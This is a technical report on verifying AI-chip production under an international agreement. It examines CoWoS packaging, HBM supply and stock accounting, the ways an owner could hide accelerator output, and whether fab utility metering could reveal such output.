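In the original version, CoWoS-S, the dies sit on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon with dense wiring and no transistors. Patel, Xie and Wong (2023), in *AI Expansion*, describe the process in detail. With the final test added, the main steps are:

1. A fab etches deep, narrow holes into a blank wafer, lines them with insulator and fills them with copper. These "through-silicon vias" will carry power and signals down through the interposer.
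2. The fab adds layers of copper wiring on top, then tiny copper pillars with solder caps.
3. A bonding machine places tested logic dies and HBM stacks on the interposer wafer, and an oven melts the solder.
4. Resin fills the gaps under the dies, and more resin encases them.
5. A grinder thins the wafer from behind to about 0.1 mm, which exposes the lower ends of the vias.
6. The line adds larger solder bumps to the exposed side, saws the wafer into modules and solders each one to a substrate, the small circuit board at the base of the package.
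7. Testers run the finished package at full power.

The last column of this table is a judgement based on general engineering practice.

| Step | Machines | Materials | Rare in ordinary packaging? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical connections | Scanner, deep silicon etcher, deposition and copper-plating machines | Blank wafers, copper-plating chemicals | Yes |
| Wiring and fine bumps | Scanner, plating and polishing machines | Copper, insulating films, solder | Wiring this fine is rare, bumps are not |
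| Placing dies | Precision bonder, oven | Flux, HBM stacks | Bonders are common, HBM is not |
| Filling and moulding | Resin dispenser, wafer-sized moulding press | Resins | Only the wafer-sized press |
| Thinning | Grinder, polisher | Polishing slurry, sometimes a carrier wafer | Grinders are common, exposing vias is not |
| Mounting | Saw, bonder | Large substrates, metal lids | Only the size of the substrate |
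| Test | High-power testers and burn-in ovens | Large sockets, liquid cooling | Yes, except for server chips |

Deep silicon etchers would be unusual at an ordinary packaging plant, but makers of HBM, camera sensors and motion sensors also own them, and an accelerator packager may not have one. Patel and colleagues note that ASE and Amkor, which package chips for other companies, have to buy silicon interposers from a chipmaker such as UMC. A process chart from Amkor (2018) starts with finished interposer wafers and goes straight to exposing the vias. Inspectors who looked only for via etching would miss such a plant.

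The wafers are better evidence, especially just after the bonder has placed the dies. Each module in the running example would have two large rectangles and eight squares about 11 mm across. An inspector could recognise that pattern without a microscope.

Counting bonders would reveal little about the scale of production. Making 100,000 accelerators requires a million placements, ten for each package. At an assumed 300 placements an hour and 75% availability, one bonder could make almost two million placements a year, so a hidden line could be quite small.

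### Silicon, organic and bridge-based versions

A large accelerator needs an interposer about three times the size of a scanner's exposure field. TSMC therefore stitches together up to four mask patterns to make a silicon interposer of about 2,500 mm². Hu, Liang and other TSMC engineers explain in *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package* that stitching errors, slow printing and defects make much larger interposers very difficult to produce.

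Their alternative, CoWoS-L, uses small silicon bridges embedded in resin. The bridges carry the finest wiring, with lines as narrow as 0.8 µm, and are placed only where neighbouring dies need it. Copper posts through the resin replace many of the vias. The team's test package had more than ten bridges, so 100,000 similar packages would need over a million. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) found this type of packaging in an Nvidia B200, with two logic dies and eight HBM stacks as in the running example.

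CoWoS-R has no silicon interposer. Its wiring runs through polymer layers, with lines about 2 µm wide, according to TSMC. Chip Scale Review (2024) describes a similar organic interposer that connects 12 chiplets and was built on a temporary transparent carrier 300 mm across. A plant that makes organic interposers needs no deep silicon etcher, so inspectors would have to look for fine copper wiring on carrier wafers.

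Panel-level packaging replaces the round wafer with a large rectangular panel and wastes less area at the edge. Packagers already use it for simpler chips. According to industry reports from 2025, TSMC's version for accelerators would be at the pilot stage in 2026 and was not expected to reach volume production before about 2028. An equipment list written for round wafers would need updating by then.

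### Capacity, and how little the running example needs

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so the figures are outside estimates. The research group Epoch AI has collected year-end figures for 2023 to 2026. More recent reports for 2026 range from just over 106,000 wafers a month (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*) to as many as 140,000 (TrendForce, 2026). For 2027, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) relays market talk of 200,000 or more, and Tom's Hardware gives a target of 227,000. The figure for 2028 comes from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026).

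| Year | TSMC's CoWoS capacity (wafers a month) |
|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 | 90,000–140,000 |
| 2027, planned | 200,000–227,000 |
| 2028, planned | 260,000 |

TSMC forecasts that its packaging capacity will grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. That would multiply capacity about nineteen times in five years.

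Figures for individual competitors are scarce. TrendForce cites an estimate that outside packagers as a group will add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. In mid-2025, DIGITIMES forecast a lower figure. It put world capacity for 2026 at 1.3 million wafers, with the "CoWoS-like" share at 28%, or about 30,000 wafers a month. It named Amkor and the Chinese company SJ Semiconductor among those expanding. Intel also competes with its own bridge-based packaging, EMIB.

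Hu and colleagues' test interposer measures 43 × 58 mm, and 20 of that size fit on a 300 mm wafer, but it is slightly too small for the running example. Two 800 mm² dies and eight HBM stacks cover 2,568 mm² if each stack measures 11 × 11 mm, as Epoch AI assumes, while the test interposer's area is 2,494 mm². An interposer about 54 mm square would hold the dies and stacks, and 16 of those fit on a wafer with a 3 mm margin at the edge.

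SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025) reports a Morgan Stanley forecast that implies a lower number, about nine chips per wafer (595,000 wafers for 5.4 million Nvidia chips). Nine is probably too low for the running example, because some of those wafers were for other products and Nvidia's newer packages are larger.

Packaging yield matters too. TSMC's CoWoS yields are above 98% (Chen, 2026, *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*), while about 75% of Huawei's two-die Ascend 910C accelerators survived packaging, according to industry sources cited in Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*.

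| Packages per wafer | Wafers needed at 98% yield | Wafers needed at 75% yield |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5,100 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 6,400 | 8,300 |
| 9 | 11,300 | 14,800 |

The middle row is the best estimate. At 98% yield, the owner would need 6,400 interposer wafers, more than the 4,400 logic wafers for the same accelerators. Spread over a year, that is about 530 a month, or 0.4% of TSMC's capacity if TSMC can process 130,000 a month. Even at the end of 2023, it would have been only about 4% of TSMC's capacity. A low packaging yield also wastes logic dies. At 75% yield, the owner would have to make 267,000 good dies instead of 200,000, which raises the number of logic wafers from 4,400 to about 5,900.

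Total capacity is therefore not a useful limit on secret production at this scale. Shortages may help inspectors a little, since a packager with no spare capacity would have to turn away a paying customer to take on secret work. In July 2026, TSMC's chief executive still described CoWoS capacity as "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). TrendForce relays a forecast that the gap between supply and demand will shrink from about 20% to 10% by the end of the year, so inspectors should not count on the shortage for long.

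### Following wafers from the fab to the packager

Finished wafers usually travel in sealed plastic boxes that hold up to 25. The fab in the running example would fill about 800 boxes a month, and about 15 of them would hold accelerator wafers. The boxes look the same from outside. If inspectors opened ten random boxes a month, they would have roughly an 89% chance of finding accelerator wafers within a year, provided the owner sent all the wafers through the inspected gate. They would need to open the boxes in a clean room to avoid ruining the wafers.

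A wafer shipment's destination helps inspectors only if they know what the plant there can do. TSMC sends all the 4 nm wafers it makes in the United States, including those for AMD and Nvidia, to Taiwan for packaging, according to Hardwareluxx's *GlobalFoundries fertigt für TSMC zukünftig Silicon Interposer*. A shipping record that listed only "Taiwan" would therefore not distinguish accelerators from other chips. Inspectors would need to know which building received the wafers and what service was ordered there. An order for the closely spaced bumps that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) needs would be unusual for an ordinary phone chip.

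Orders for interposers are more revealing. Tom's Hardware's *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US* explains that an interposer's design depends on the number, size and position of the logic dies and HBM stacks, so anyone with the layout can see what kind of package it is for. The work can also be spread across companies. Under the five-year, $2 billion deal described in the article, GlobalFoundries will make interposers in New York State from 2028, and TSMC will use them in its own packages. Interposers need no advanced transistors, so an agreement that covered only advanced fabs would leave out the factories that make them.

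Orders for large substrates are another sign to watch for. Hu and colleagues' test package measures 70 × 76 mm, many times the area of a phone processor's package. The running example needs at least 100,000 substrates of about that size. However, AMD's recent server processors come in packages almost as large, so these orders would be suspicious only from a company with no server business.

Test equipment has the same limitation. A phone processor uses a few watts, while a large accelerator can use 1,000 W or more and needs a tester with liquid cooling and a high-capacity power supply. Many makers also run chips hot for hours, a step called burn-in, so that weak ones fail before delivery. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators take three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, and that the next, Rubin, could take up to seven times as long. At an assumed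 two hours per package, the running example would keep about 30 test positions busy for a year. Those positions would be easy to notice in a plant that normally tests phone chips, but not in one that tests server processors.

Packaging is a late sign because it would begin 10 to 19 weeks after the first wafer start. That range combines nine to fifteen weeks in the fab with the one to four weeks that Epoch AI assumes logic wafers wait for testing and cutting. Epoch AI assumes that packaging, assembly and final test take about eight more weeks, so the first accelerators would be ready 18 to 27 weeks after the first wafer start. The interposers have to be ready when packaging begins, so the order for them probably arrives while the logic wafers are still in the fab. Building a new packaging line would give more warning, because Chen reports equipment lead times of at least seven to nine months.

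### Packaging on site or elsewhere

If the owner packages the accelerators on the fab's site, resident inspectors can see HBM and substrates arrive, watch the bonders, and compare the number of finished packages with the number of logic wafers.

If another company packages the chips, inspectors at the fab lose most of this evidence. They can still examine the dies, the spacing of the contacts and the shipping records, but not the bonding floor, the memory deliveries, the final test or the count of finished packages. The packager's other customers may refuse to let inspectors see their products, and the plant may be in a country that has not joined the agreement. Separate companies can also supply the interposers, do the packaging and test the result, so there may be no single site with a complete record.

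A company can package its chips far from the fab where it makes them. TSMC's Arizona packaging plants are not due to open until 2029, and Amkor's US site is due in 2028, according to The Vanguard USA's *GlobalFoundries lands $2B TSMC interposer deal in New York*. An agreement would have to give inspectors access to packagers as well as fabs, and set rules for matching the wafers a fab ships to those the packager receives.

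### Other products on the same lines

Epoch AI estimates that the accelerators of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used about 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2025, but only about 10% of its advanced logic capacity. Another Epoch AI estimate, with different timing assumptions, puts these shares at over 90% and about 12%. A wafer on a CoWoS line is therefore far more likely to be for an accelerator than a wafer in an advanced logic fab is. Some of the remaining CoWoS capacity is for AI chips from companies that Epoch AI does not track, and some is probably unused.

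Programmable chips, whose circuits the customer can rewire after manufacture, are among the oldest exceptions. SemiWiki's *CoWoS® (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate) Wiki* lists Xilinx, which makes such chips, as a CoWoS customer since about 2013. Some router chips use HBM to hold data waiting to be sent, and Intel has sold server processors with HBM. All of these could look like accelerators on the packaging line, and inspectors would have to examine the logic die to tell them apart. Tom's Hardware reports that server processors are competing with accelerators for advanced packaging, so its use may become a weaker sign of accelerator production.

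Packaging helps distinguish gaming chips from AI accelerators when the die alone is not enough. Consumer graphics processors from AMD and Nvidia do not use CoWoS, according to Centrum.cz's *TSMC zdraží pouzdření CoWoS o 20 %*. A fab declared for gaming chips would therefore have no obvious reason to send wafers to a CoWoS line. The same article says AMD's next PC processors will use InFO, a cheaper TSMC method that Amkor also offers.

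InFO is also the main reason a phone-chip plant could be mistaken for one making AI accelerators. Insights From Leading Edge (2016) describes the rumoured steps for packaging Apple's A10 phone processor with InFO: workers mould separate dies into a new wafer, polish it and add copper wiring. A plant that does this already has wafer-sized moulding presses and machines for fine wiring. According to reports in 2025, Apple was expected to go further and put processor and memory side by side in a wafer-level package for its 2026 phones. If that becomes common, several dies on one wafer will no longer be unusual at a phone-chip packager, and inspectors will have to look for HBM and very large interposers. An analyst quoted in Business Standard's *After memory, AI drives up chip costs* claims that flagship phones already use CoWoS in much the same way as AI chips, but the article says most consumer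 devices do not, and the analyst may have meant InFO.

### Accelerators with simpler packaging

An owner could avoid CoWoS-type lines by making accelerators without HBM. Nvidia's L40S, the data-centre card with a gaming die, has ordinary graphics memory on the circuit board around the package. This gives it less memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read each second. Nvidia lists 864 gigabytes a second for the L40S and about 8,000 for the B200. To produce each new word of an answer, a chip has to read most of an AI model's parameters from memory. If those parameters take up 40 gigabytes, the B200 could read them 200 times a second and the L40S about 22 times.

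The gap is smaller when a chip serves many users at once, because it reads the parameters once for all of them. The gap also matters less for work that is mainly arithmetic, such as processing a long prompt. Nvidia designed the Rubin CPX for this work, using a single logic die and graphics memory. SemiAnalysis judged its low-precision arithmetic very strong for one die compared with the two-die R200. A violator could therefore build useful accelerators with ordinary packaging, although they would generate text slowly.

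Using older advanced packaging reduces performance less. Nvidia used CoWoS-S for its A100 and H100 accelerators, but Blackwell needed newer packaging because its two dies exchange 10 terabytes of data a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shifts to CoWoS-L packaging for Blackwell GPU production ramp-up*. The owner in the running example could put each die in its own package with four HBM stacks. He would get 200,000 accelerators, each with about half the power, and a slower connection between them.

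Huawei's newest designs, the Ascend 950PR and 950DT, have the same compute die but different memory. Epoch AI puts the 950PR's memory bandwidth at 1.6 terabytes a second and the 950DT's at 4.

### Dies that wait in storage

An owner can also make the logic dies now and package them later. According to US government officials cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, Huawei did this with the dies TSMC had made for it, all of which it had received. According to The Decoder, SemiAnalysis estimated that this stock supplied much of Huawei's production in 2024 and 2025. The company shipped about 507,000 accelerators in 2024 and was on course to ship another 805,000 in 2025.

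The dies in the running example would be easy to hide, because on uncut wafers they fill fewer than 180 boxes, which fit in a small storeroom. Inspectors who relied on signs of packaging would find nothing until the owner took the dies out of storage, perhaps after the agreement had collapsed. A packaging line with enough capacity could then turn them into accelerators within months.

Some unpackaged stock is normal because wafers wait weeks for testing and cutting. Inspectors should therefore record how many wafers of each design the fab finishes, where they go and how many the packager uses. Accelerator-sized dies that stay in storage for more than a few months would need an explanation even if they had never been packaged.

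## What do deliveries of high-bandwidth memory show?

A packaging line can't start on an accelerator until its HBM stacks have arrived. The 100,000 accelerators in the running example need 800,000 stacks, eight each, and very few other products use this memory. The four accelerator designers that fill most of TSMC's CoWoS lines bought over 90% of the world's HBM by value in 2025, Epoch AI estimates, but used only a small share of the world's advanced logic dies. A tray of HBM stacks is therefore much stronger evidence of accelerator production than a box of advanced logic wafers.

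A draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book on the dangers of superhuman AI, suggests monitoring HBM production along with logic fabs and packaging. Its notes say that inspectors could recognise current AI chips partly by their large amount of HBM, but do not explain how to count the stacks. The method below adapts the bookkeeping that nuclear inspectors use for uranium and plutonium. Applying it to HBM is this report's inference.

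### Why accelerators need HBM, and how a stack is made

*Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that an AI chip with slow memory spends much of its time waiting for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is fast mainly because it has many data lines. An HBM3 stack has 1,024, each carrying 6.4 gigabits a second, for a total of 819 gigabytes a second. An ordinary server memory module with 64 lines at the same speed delivers about 51 gigabytes a second. CSIS also cites an estimate that HBM makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip.

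A stack consists of thin DRAM dies on top of a base die, which passes data between the memory and the logic die. The usual steps are:

1. A memory fab makes DRAM dies on a wafer, each with thousands of through-silicon vias to connect the layers.
2. Workers glue the wafer to a carrier, and a grinder thins it to around 50 µm, less than the thickness of a sheet of paper.
3. Testers find the faulty dies, and a saw cuts the wafer up.
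4. A bonder places the good dies on a base die one above the other, and heat joins the tiny solder bumps between them.
5. Resin fills the gaps and encases the stack.
6. Testers run the finished stack at high speed and high temperature.

An HBM3E stack has 8 or 12 memory dies and holds 24 or 36 gigabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. One bad layer can ruin the stack. If each layer is good 97% of the time, 69% of 12-die stacks will work.

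### Who makes HBM in late 2026

Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK hynix had 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures in 박's *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (2026). Samsung's share was 15% a year earlier.

HBM3E still accounted for most of these sales, but the next generation, HBM4, is in production. It doubles the number of data lines to 2,048. Samsung began commercial shipments in February 2026, and Micron had shipped more than $1 billion worth by June, according to 김's *삼성 이어 마이크론도 “HBM4 매출 10억달러 돌파…생산 극대화 집중”*. The same article quotes Nvidia's chief executive saying all three suppliers were qualified and producing HBM4. However, Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* mentions delays in the HBM4 rollout.

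China's largest DRAM maker, CXMT, is well behind SK hynix in high-bandwidth memory. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, reports that CXMT's yields are 20% to 30%. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* gives a figure of about 70% for SK hynix. According to the same article, CXMT's HBM3E samples performed more like SK hynix's older HBM3. CXMT plans limited production by the end of 2026. A smaller Chinese company, XMC, has been building a line for 3,000 wafers a month since early 2024, but nobody has confirmed any output from it.

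An agreement could begin with the records of three suppliers, but it would also need CXMT's and, perhaps soon, those of several other Chinese firms.

### A second link to logic fabs

In HBM3E, the base die is made on a memory process and mainly passes signals through. TrendForce (2025) reported that SK hynix and Samsung were working with foundries on logic-type base dies for HBM4. Samsung now makes its own HBM4 base dies on a 4 nm-class process, so an advanced logic fab can contribute to an accelerator without making the main die.

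If a base die covers the same 11 × 11 mm as the stack, about 520 fit on a wafer. At the defect density assumed in the running example, 95% of them would work, and 800,000 stacks would take about 1,600 logic wafers. Base dies would be easy to overlook at a fab declared for phone chips, because they are about the size of a phone processor. Their through-silicon vias are the best way to tell them apart, since ordinary phone processors have none.

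That difference may not last, because Huawei plans to stack two layers of logic in its phone processors from 2026, according to Epoch AI, and stacked logic can also need vertical connections. A base die also doesn't prove that the fab's owner is making accelerators, because the owner may just be supplying a memory company. Inspectors should ask who ordered the die and which package it is for. Nvidia is developing custom base dies that take over some of the logic die's memory control, and a design like that would point to a particular accelerator.

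### The stack account

Inspectors can check a packager's HBM with one line of arithmetic:

opening stock + deliveries − stacks in declared packages − scrap − closing stock = unexplained stacks

At a plant that packages only phone chips, nearly every term should be zero, and even a single delivery of HBM would need an explanation. The account is more useful at a plant that also packages declared accelerators, because the plant could package undeclared ones alongside them.

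Suppose such a plant declares a million accelerators a year, each with eight stacks, and has a packaging yield of 98%. It would scrap about 163,000 stacks a year in failed packages. Suppose it also packages the 100,000 secret accelerators from the running example. Those would take about 816,000 stacks at the same yield. These figures are invented for the example.

| Entry | Stacks |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 1,200,000 |
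| Deliveries | + 9,179,000 |
| In declared packages | − 8,000,000 |
| Scrap from declared packages | − 163,000 |
| Closing stock | − 1,400,000 |
| Unexplained | 816,000 |

With accurate records, the secret production is obvious. The owner would therefore try to falsify the entries that are hardest to check:

| Change to the account | Unexplained stacks |
|---|---|
| None | 816,000 |
| Owner overstates closing stock by 10% | 676,000 |
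| Owner declares a packaging yield of 95% | 558,000 |
| Owner declares a packaging yield of 90% | 90,000 |
| Owner declares a packaging yield of 89% | None |

A plant's operator could account for all the missing memory by falsely reporting a yield of 89%, and inspectors might find that figure plausible for a new and complicated package. Inspectors could also wrongly suspect an honest operator. If they assumed a yield of 98% when the true yield was 95%, 258,000 stacks would seem to be missing.

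Inspectors should therefore require the plant to keep its failed packages until someone has counted them. An owner who claimed a 90% yield would have to show inspectors about 111,000 failed packages, when only about 20,000 of the declared packages had really failed. He might make up the difference with dummy silicon. Published HBM standards provide for an electronic record in each stack with its maker, week of manufacture and serial number, so inspectors could read the records from a random sample of stacks and compare them with the suppliers' shipping lists.

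Closing stock is easier to count than scrap, but it can be very large. Epoch AI assumes that HBM made up about half of Nvidia's raw materials for graphics processors in January 2026. Its figures imply that Nvidia held about $1.4 billion of HBM, or 2.6 million 36-gigabyte stacks at $15 a gigabyte. A 10% error in counting that stock would equal a third of the HBM that the running example needs.

### World output is too large a denominator

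TrendForce forecast in May 2025 that suppliers would ship more than 30 billion gigabits of HBM in 2026. That is about 104 million stacks if each holds 36 gigabytes. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to use 52% of the world's HBM to make 5.9 million accelerators in 2026, which implies a similar total of about 91 million stacks if each accelerator has eight.

The running example needs less than 1% of that. Even a 2% error in a worldwide account would be about two million stacks, so inspectors have to keep a separate account for each site and each customer.

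The comparison is very different for a country that depends on Chinese HBM. SemiAnalysis projected that CXMT would make 2 million stacks in 2026, according to The Decoder. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* gives a best guess of 7 million for all Chinese makers, while Epoch AI's estimate implies only about 1.2 million usable stacks. Much of the difference probably comes from timing, because Epoch AI treats CXMT's planned capacity as a year-end figure and allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an accelerator. Depending on the estimate, 800,000 stacks would be 11% to about 65% of China's annual output, enough that other Chinese chip designers would notice if they went missing.

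The stacks are so small that customs officers looking for bulky freight would miss them. Without trays, 800,000 of them would take up roughly 70 litres, about the volume of a large suitcase, and would be worth over $400 million at Epoch AI's assumed price.

Orders for high-bandwidth memory give earlier warning than deliveries. The stacks don't have to arrive until packaging begins, 10 to 19 weeks after the first logic wafer start. But the memory maker has to begin at about the same time as the logic fab, if Epoch AI's estimate of five months to make the memory is right. Buyers also commit early when supply is tight. TrendForce's *2Q26 HBM Market Dynamics and Forecast* (2026) noted in June that negotiations over 2027 contracts had started. A supplier's order book might therefore reveal a plan to make accelerators before the new photomasks reach the fab.

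### Signs that a memory line is converting to HBM

An owner could avoid the known suppliers by making HBM on a line declared for ordinary DRAM. Such a line already has most of the machines it needs, and the extra ones are mainly for the end of the process. Epoch AI lists these tools and their suppliers.

| Sign | What inspectors would see | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Through-silicon vias | Deep silicon etchers and copper-filling machines | Stacked memory for large server modules |
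| Thin wafers | More grinders, plus machines that glue wafers to carriers | Phone memory and flash also use thin dies |
| Stack bonders | Machines that place dies on top of one another with micrometre accuracy | Other stacked chips |
| Longer test | Extra testers for finished stacks, with heating and cooling | A new product or a quality problem |
| Lower output | Fewer gigabytes of ordinary memory per wafer started | Falling yield or a change of product |

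Vias are the most useful of these signs because most DRAM has none and inspectors can find them on the wafer itself. A line with via etchers, stack bonders and testers for finished stacks would be very hard to explain as an ordinary memory line. This ranking is an inference from how factories build the stacks.

Export records would cover only part of this equipment. CSIS reports that in December 2024 the US extended its export controls to advanced machines for making vias. According to Epoch AI, however, the controls cover etchers from Lam Research but not from Tokyo Electron, and they exempt most bonding and dicing machines. Tom's Hardware reported in January 2026 that the Chinese firms Naura, Maxwell and U-Preseason are also developing tools for assembling HBM.

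A drop in ordinary memory output is a weak sign at this scale. A gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of standard DDR5 memory, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs, which attributes the figure to Tom's Hardware. If each memory die has the same footprint as the stack and 70% of the dies end up in working stacks, the running example needs about 17,000 memory wafers for 8-die stacks or 26,000 for 12-die stacks. That is several times the 4,400 logic wafers it needs, but about 2% of a year's wafer starts at one of CXMT's fabs, which can each process around 100,000 wafers a month.

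The fab's total output in gigabytes would fall by 1% to 1.5%, a drop that ordinary progress could easily hide. CXMT says its latest DRAM generation gets at least 50% more dies from each wafer than the one before.

Inspectors may also have to look at two sites. CXMT is building a separate plant in Shanghai, due by the end of 2026, to stack and package HBM. An inspector at the memory fab might then see the vias but not the bonders that join the stacked chips.

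### What Huawei's memory supply shows

Huawei's Ascend accelerators are the best available test of how well HBM tracks accelerator production. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, named HBM as the bottleneck in Ascend production, and Epoch AI reached the same conclusion for 2026. The shortage led Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers to raise the prices of their accelerators by 20% to 50% in September 2026, according to CNews' *Дерзкий новичок из Китая взялся за выпуск передовой памяти для ИИ-ускорителей* (2026), citing Reuters.

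Production continued despite a shortage of new HBM because Chinese firms had bought a large stock in advance. The Decoder, citing SemiAnalysis's figures, reports that they accumulated about 13 million stacks before the US controls took effect. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of these, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the controls and their start. SemiAnalysis expected the stock to run out by the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, Huawei is still using it in 2026, partly because smuggled memory made it last longer.

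Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips, with these sources of memory:

| Chips | Number | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Probably not HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Old stock, stretched by HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | New HBM from CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

If this estimate is right, an inspector who looked only at new deliveries from Chinese HBM makers would account for 16% of the chips. The estimate is rough, especially for smuggling. Epoch AI inferred the smuggled amount from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory and calls the result highly speculative.

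Sources also disagree about whether the 950PR, the largest row, uses HBM. Epoch AI thinks it uses something close to phone memory, because its bandwidth is low and a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the logic dies for HBM. Tom's Hardware describes it as carrying 112 gigabytes of HBM, and Huawei calls the memory a proprietary kind of HBM. An agreement would need to define HBM by its physical properties rather than by brand name. The US export rule does this by dividing a stack's bandwidth by its area and restricting anything above 3.3 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. An 11 × 11 mm HBM3 stack comes to 6.8.

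An account of HBM deliveries should include every generation, because a high threshold would leave out older memory that still works in accelerators. CSIS, citing an analysis, says the US limit allows HBM2, which dates from 2016, although the rule bars buyers from using it in AI chips. Epoch AI says that much of the Samsung stock was HBM2E, one generation newer, and Huawei built the 910C with it.

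The most important figure for an agreement is probably the stock of HBM already held when it begins. The 13 million stacks that Chinese firms saved up would supply the running example 16 times over without any new deliveries. Inspectors would need several years of sales records from the HBM makers as well as a count on the first day. They should also watch for a surge in orders while governments are still negotiating, since the rush before December 2024 shows how quickly a buyer can react.

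A factory could also get HBM from finished products. SemiAnalysis alleged in 2025 that HBM had reached China in simple packages, each with a cheap logic die, and that workers could remove the HBM from these packages. Removing a stack without damaging it is delicate, and there are no reliable public figures on how many survive. Even so, a stack in a declared package may not stay there. Inspectors could later check the serial numbers in a sample of packages, or look for the same numbers among new deliveries.

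### Accelerators that do not use HBM

TrendForce noted in October 2025 that high-end AI chips relied heavily on HBM, while mid-range ones mainly used graphics memory. The alternatives to HBM all have drawbacks, but some are good enough for certain tasks.

| Memory | Example | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics memory on the circuit board | Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 | Long prompts and smaller models |
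| Phone-type memory | Axera AX8860P; probably Huawei's 950PR | Running small models cheaply; long prompts in Huawei's case |
| DRAM bonded onto the processor | Designs by PieceMakers | Running models, if production succeeds |
| Memory inside the logic die | Groq's processors | Very fast answers from models spread over many chips |
| Wafer-scale chip | Cerebras WSE-3 | Very fast answers, and some training |

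A company can divide the work between two chips and reserve its scarce HBM for one of them, as Huawei does. The 950PR processes prompts, where slower memory matters less, while the 950DT generates the answers and gets the HBM. An inspector at the logic fab would see the same wafers for both chips, but a record of HBM deliveries would cover only the 950DT.

Memory inside the logic die is much faster than HBM but takes up a lot of silicon. Groq's first processor had 230 megabytes of it, so holding a model with 40 gigabytes of parameters would take at least 174 of these chips. Training would take far more because it has to store much more than the parameters. These designs are now commercially significant. Nvidia agreed to license Groq's technology in December 2025, and OpenAI agreed to buy computing capacity from Cerebras the following month.

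Cerebras makes one chip from almost an entire wafer. The WSE-3 measures 46,225 mm², is made on a 5 nm-class process and has 44 gigabytes of memory on the chip, so the 40-gigabyte model would just fit. If the design could work around every defect, the owner in the running example could make the same area of working logic from about 3,500 wafers, fewer than the 4,400 he needs for separate dies. The memory and packaging checks would both miss these chips because they use neither HBM nor CoWoS. An inspector at the fab would notice them, because a wafer that holds a single chip looks different from every other wafer on a phone-chip line.

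## Would a fab's use of electricity, water, gases and chemicals give the switch away?

Every wafer in a fab uses electricity, water, gases and chemicals, whichever chip is on it. Fabs already meter most of these for their own accounts, and the readings reveal much less about a customer's design than examining a wafer would, so owners might accept inspectors reading the meters more readily than most other checks. Inspectors could use the readings to detect a new production hall or a stopped line. The readings probably wouldn't reveal the switch in the running example, in which the owner puts about 4,400 accelerator wafers a year through a line that starts 240,000.

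*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) proposes monitoring electricity use to confirm that a fab has shut down, which is much easier than telling what it makes. The resource figures below come from chipmakers, equipment makers and life-cycle studies, which add up the environmental impact of making a product. Using these figures to test for a secret switch is an inference, and nobody seems to have tried it on a real fab.

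### Where the electricity and water go

*Enabling climate aware process development for IC chip manufacturing* (Gallagher, 2025) attributes 40–50% of a fab's electricity use to equipment other than the process machines. Fans push filtered air through the clean room day and night, and chillers remove the heat. Gallagher works at imec, a Belgian research centre that models the resource use of a typical high-volume fab.

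That share is only a rough guide to how much of the power use is fixed. Water purification takes place outside the process machines, but the electricity it uses rises with production. The machines draw power even when they are empty, because their vacuum pumps and heaters keep running. For example, TSMC's *2025 Sustainability Report* describes heated scrubbers that destroy the waste gases from each machine. The backup scrubbers also have to stay at 700–1,000 °C in case the main ones fail. Treating half of the electricity as fixed is a reasonable assumption, but the true share could easily be higher.

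Fabs also burn some fuel. According to SemiWiki, they use it to heat the building and the incoming air, to warm water before purification and, in some systems, to burn off fluorinated gases. A few fabs also generate electricity with natural gas. Heating depends much more on the weather than on production.

The split in this table is based partly on these sources and partly on general engineering practice.

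| Resource | Mostly fixed | Rises with each wafer |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Clean-room air, cooling, idle machines | Exposure, etching, deposition |
| Ultrapure water | Circulation that keeps the pipes clean | Rinsing after cleaning and polishing |
| Nitrogen | Purging of machines and pipes | A small extra amount |
| Hydrogen | Steady flow through EUV machines | Crystal growth and heat treatment |
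| Fluorinated gases | Very little | Etching, cleaning of deposition chambers |
| Photoresist and polishing slurry | Flushing of supply lines, test runs | Coating and polishing |
| Blank wafers | Test wafers | One for each wafer start |

### How much one wafer uses

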